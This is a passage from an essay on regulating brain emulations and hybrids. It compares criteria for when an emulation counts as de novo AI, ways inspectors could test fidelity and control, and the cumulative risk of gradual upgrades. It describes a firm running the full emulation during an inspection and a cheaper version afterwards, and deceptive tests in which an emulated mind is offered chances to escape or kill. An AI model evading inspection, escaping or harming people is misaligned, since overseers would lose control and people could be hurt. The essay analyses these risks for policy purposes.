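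The table shows the result of applying each criterion to the engineer's five stages and the two other systems, assuming that the designed parts never need more than a hundred chips and that the imitation-trained network works as its proposer hopes.

| System | Origin | Share | Fidelity | Goals | Overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tool model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: coupled module | Yes | Yes | Decreasing | Mixed | Unclear |
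| C: pruning | Yes | Yes | Only for chip design | Mixed | Unclear |
| D: distillation | Disputed | Yes | Only for minutes | Unclear | Unclear |
| E: splicing | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imitation-trained AI | Disputed | No | In behaviour only | Yes | No emulated part |
| Cognitive Emulation | No | No | No | No | No emulated part |

The criteria agree only about stage A and Cognitive Emulation. Stage E counts as an emulation only under the share criterion, and the imitation-trained network has the person's goals without any of her neurons. A law based on share would allow the firm to take the engineer all the way to stage E.

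Lawmakers could combine the criteria and require a review before any change that might cause a system to fail one of them. The engineer's firm would then have to stop before adding the module. The rule would also delay many harmless improvements, such as a better cure for dyslexia. The delay seems acceptable if a review takes a week, but not if it takes a year and foreign competitors don't have to wait.

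### Vague boundaries and workable thresholds

The argument that there is no boundary applies the paradox of the heap, the puzzle about grains of sand mentioned earlier, to synapses. By this reasoning, the engineer is an emulation when all her synapses are running, and deleting one synapse can't change that, so she must still be one when none are left.

Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong, but its conclusion is false. A vague boundary has clear cases on both sides and doubtful ones in between. If there were no boundary, even the apparently clear cases would be alike in every way that matters, but an intact emulation differs from Cognitive Emulation in ways that matter.

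Laws often use exact numbers to settle vague boundaries. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although people mature gradually, and most American states set the drink-driving limit at 0.08% blood alcohol. These numbers are partly arbitrary, but they work because age and blood alcohol are related to maturity and impairment, easy for officials to measure, and hard to fake.

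None of the five criteria has all of these advantages. Share is easy to measure, but a precise figure won't help much because share has little to do with control. Goals have a great deal to do with control, but nobody knows how to measure them reliably.

The engineer also differs from a heap of sand because her stages vary in origin, fidelity and control at once. Lawmakers could define a heap by picking a number of grains, but for her they would have to decide how much each of the three matters before they could set a limit on any of them. Disagreement about how much each matters is disagreement about what the rule is for, and a more exact definition of "emulation" wouldn't settle it.

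Once they have settled that, they can allow a margin of error. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, answers the objection that no copy matches its original perfectly. He says that scientific models already come with a tolerance, and that a copy is good enough if the properties that matter stay within it. Which properties matter depends on the purpose. An artificial heart made of metal and ceramic copies a heart's pumping, while a heart printed from living cells copies its tissue but can't pump blood. Similarly, a hybrid could closely match the engineer's skill at chip design but differ greatly from her in caution.

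### A precise test in the wrong place

Brinz also lists six criteria for duplicating a brain, based on one published brain model. The duplicate must contain:

- objects with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses
- neurons whose voltages spike
- activity that depends on the movement of ions
- synapses that dopamine and enzymes regulate
- synapses that change over both short and long periods
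- appropriate connections between them all.

An inspector could check these conditions quite objectively, but ordinary digital emulations fail them because the computer only represents the movement of ions. Brinz would count rows of matches that set each other alight as a duplicate of a forest fire, but not a laptop simulation of the fire.

This may matter a great deal for consciousness, which some philosophers think depends on the brain's physical processes. But it puts the boundary in the wrong place for the rule about de novo AI. All five stages of the engineer run on digital chips, so all five fail the test, and the firm could take her from stage A to stage E without crossing the boundary.

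### What an inspector could measure

Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether a brain emulation is faithful. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) rates 12 landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but that their behaviour has had little testing.

Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because small errors grow over time and a living brain doesn't respond the same way twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any deviation smaller than the brain's own variation between repeated trials. The zebrafish benchmark mentioned earlier follows this approach. It gives a model 10 seconds of activity to work from and scores its average error across more than 70,000 neurons.

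Inspectors could do something similar with the engineer's decisions. Suppose they run her unmodified copy twice, with different random noise, and the runs disagree on 4% of decisions. If the modified engineer disagrees with the original on 6%, the extra two percentage points need an explanation. Inspectors would need about 1,900 decisions for each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. At ten minutes per decision, the runs would take nearly 1,300 hours of emulated thought and cost between $10 million and $50 million at the memo's prices. A firm could afford this for a major upgrade, but not every week.

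Another option is to look only at behaviour. Zador and others have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal passes if it behaves like a real one in new surroundings. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this more of a concept than a finished benchmark. The test also ignores internal differences, so a good imitation would pass.

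For people, Linssen and Koene recommend combining many tests. Some would compare the timing and synchrony of spikes. Others would be ordinary psychological tests of memory, planning and attention, and questions about private memories and the person's field of expertise. They would take the first measurements immediately after uploading, because someone who has just become software may understandably soon change. But no standard set of tests exists, and they consider even a thorough set "necessary, but not sufficient".

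The choice of situations matters as much as the number of tests. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) argues that a model can predict a brain's ordinary activity well and still be wrong about how the brain responds to an intervention. It recommends testing models on interventions that their builders did not use to fit them. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) adds that a model with the wrong structure can pass tests that cover only a narrow range of situations. The engineer's firm made this mistake when it tested her only on chip design. Inspectors should choose unfamiliar situations and keep them secret from the firm.

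Establishing which part of a hybrid is responsible for a decision is harder, even with complete access. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied models of fly vision in which a researcher can switch off any connection between cell types. The models' wiring came from a real fly, but ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task showed some of the same motion illusions. Dhawan also tested a fast method for estimating how much each connection matters. The estimates ranked the connections well, with a correlation of 0.87, when they were calculated as if an average signal replaced each removed connection, as in the actual experiment. The correlation fell to 0.13 when they were calculated as if nothing replaced it.

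A law about which part of a hybrid is in control would have to specify the test method as well as the limit. Otherwise, two honest inspectors could remove the same module, replace its signals in different ways, and reach different conclusions. The law would also have to specify how to run shuffling tests.

Inspectors also have to know that the system they tested is the one the firm uses. Linssen and Koene point out that an operator could replace neurons with more or less detailed versions while an emulation is running, one region at a time. A firm could therefore run the engineer in full during an inspection and switch to a less detailed version afterwards. Inspectors couldn't detect the switch by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved file and checking it later, as they could with ordinary software, because the engineer's synapses change whenever she learns something. The firm would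 have to keep a tamper-proof log that separated learning from editing.

Some parts of an inspection should be easier. Carboncopies runs a challenge in which researchers reconstruct artificial brains whose wiring the organisers already know. This can show how reliable a scanning method is before anyone uses it on a person. Early emulations would also be hard to hide, because Stage A needs about 40,000 chips, which would probably fill a large data centre. Stage E needs only a few hundred, so the later and more worrying hybrids would be much easier to run in secret.

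### Testing a mind that may be conscious

The most informative tests may be morally wrong to carry out. The company in Bradley and Saad's story tests whether Emma is safe by repeatedly deceiving her into believing she has escaped. It gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and when she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It also tests whether she stays loyal after betrayal and bereavement. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this process probably wrongs her, including deception, surveillance, suffering and the destruction of many of her copies.

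Much of this follows from the purpose of the tests. Inspectors learn little from a loyalty test if the person being tested knows that nothing is at stake. Detecting rare failures also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the engineer would betray her employer in fewer than one in 1,000 tempting situations, inspectors would have to see her resist about 3,000 in a row. If they stopped at 300 to spare her, they could rule out only a rate above one in 100.

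The company might claim self-defence. Bradley and Saad reply that it destroyed many early versions of Emma that were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the company itself created the danger. They also don't think it could make up for the harm by giving her pleasant experiences later, because that doesn't generally undo a wrong, and making one copy happy doesn't compensate a different copy that the company deleted.

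Unlike Emma, the engineer was a person before anyone scanned her, so she could agree in advance to a certain number of deceptive tests, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do. Her consent would count for less after the firm had modified her, since the modification might be the reason she agreed. Inspectors should therefore ask the original before each upgrade. They could also store copies instead of deleting them, and rely more on decisions she makes in her real work. These measures would make testing more humane, but the evidence would be weaker or take longer to collect.

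Bradley and Saad argue that developers should delay building such minds until they know how to test them ethically, though they don't claim that ethical testing is impossible. This is awkward for the emulation-first argument, because the greatest advantage of emulations seemed to be that developers could restart the same person from the same state thousands of times, and it may be wrong to make full use of that ability.

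Linssen and Koene want the law to set a minimum fidelity for a different reason, to protect emulated people from operators who run them too cheaply. A person in a low-quality emulation might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature. Such a law could also restrict the pruning at stage C, even if no one was worried about de novo AI.

### Total risk along a path

The emulation-first argument doesn't need a sharp line between emulations and de novo AI. It can instead compare the total risk of different paths to advanced AI. Suppose a path has *n* steps, and *r*ᵢ is the probability of catastrophe at step *i*, given that the world survived the earlier ones. The total risk is

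*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ).

The original argument is the special case with two steps, the arrival of emulations and the second transition. On a path through hybrids, each added module, pruning or splice can be a separate step. Obtaining emulations first is worthwhile if that path carries less total risk than the one the world would otherwise take.

| Number of steps | Risk per step | Total risk |
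|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 8% |

Twenty small steps can be more dangerous than one large one. Together they are safer than a single step with a 20% risk only if each has a risk below about 1.1%. Dividing a dangerous change into smaller steps doesn't guarantee this, because the total risk may stay the same.

Gradual change helps if people can find and correct errors before the next step. Suppose each of 20 upgrades has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that would eventually be catastrophic. If reviews catch half of these faults in time, the risk per upgrade falls to 1% and the total risk to 18%. If they catch four fifths, the total risk is 8%. Reviews have to catch about 45% of the faults for the total risk to match that of a single step.

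In practice, the comparison favours gradual change less than this suggests. Developers could also test a single large step before taking it, which might remove some of the 20% risk. Reviews between small steps have the advantage of using experience with the previous version, but only if its faults have had time to appear. A firm that upgrades its engineer every month will miss a change in her values that takes a year to affect her decisions.

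The risk may also vary between steps, and if Eth's J-curve is roughly right, it is highest in the middle. Ten steps at 0.5% and ten at 2% give a total risk of about 22%, slightly more than the single step. Some dangers depend on time rather than on the number of steps, so a world that spent decades with poorly understood hybrids could face a high risk even if nobody upgraded them further. But a gradual path also gives people a chance to stop. Stopping after five steps at 2% each would keep the total risk to about 10%, and an emulation with a tool model might be a good place to stop if competitors could agree to it.

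De novo AI, the alternative to emulations, also develops gradually. Its developers release a series of models and can test each one before building the next. They do not need to scan anyone, and their systems are already easier to inspect than brains. Gradual change therefore favours emulations only if people could catch more errors in emulations than in de novo AI, or if the errors they missed would do less harm.

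A government could apply this reasoning without deciding when an emulation becomes de novo AI. It could bar firms from making another major change to a powerful system until inspectors have compared the current version with the original and tested who can overrule whom. Officials would still have to define a major change, and a firm might split one into several minor ones. Assessing the combined effect of all changes since the last full inspection would make such splitting harder to get away with. The rule could cover emulations, hybrids and designed AI. If a system did not come from a scanned person, inspectors could compare it with an approved earlier version instead.
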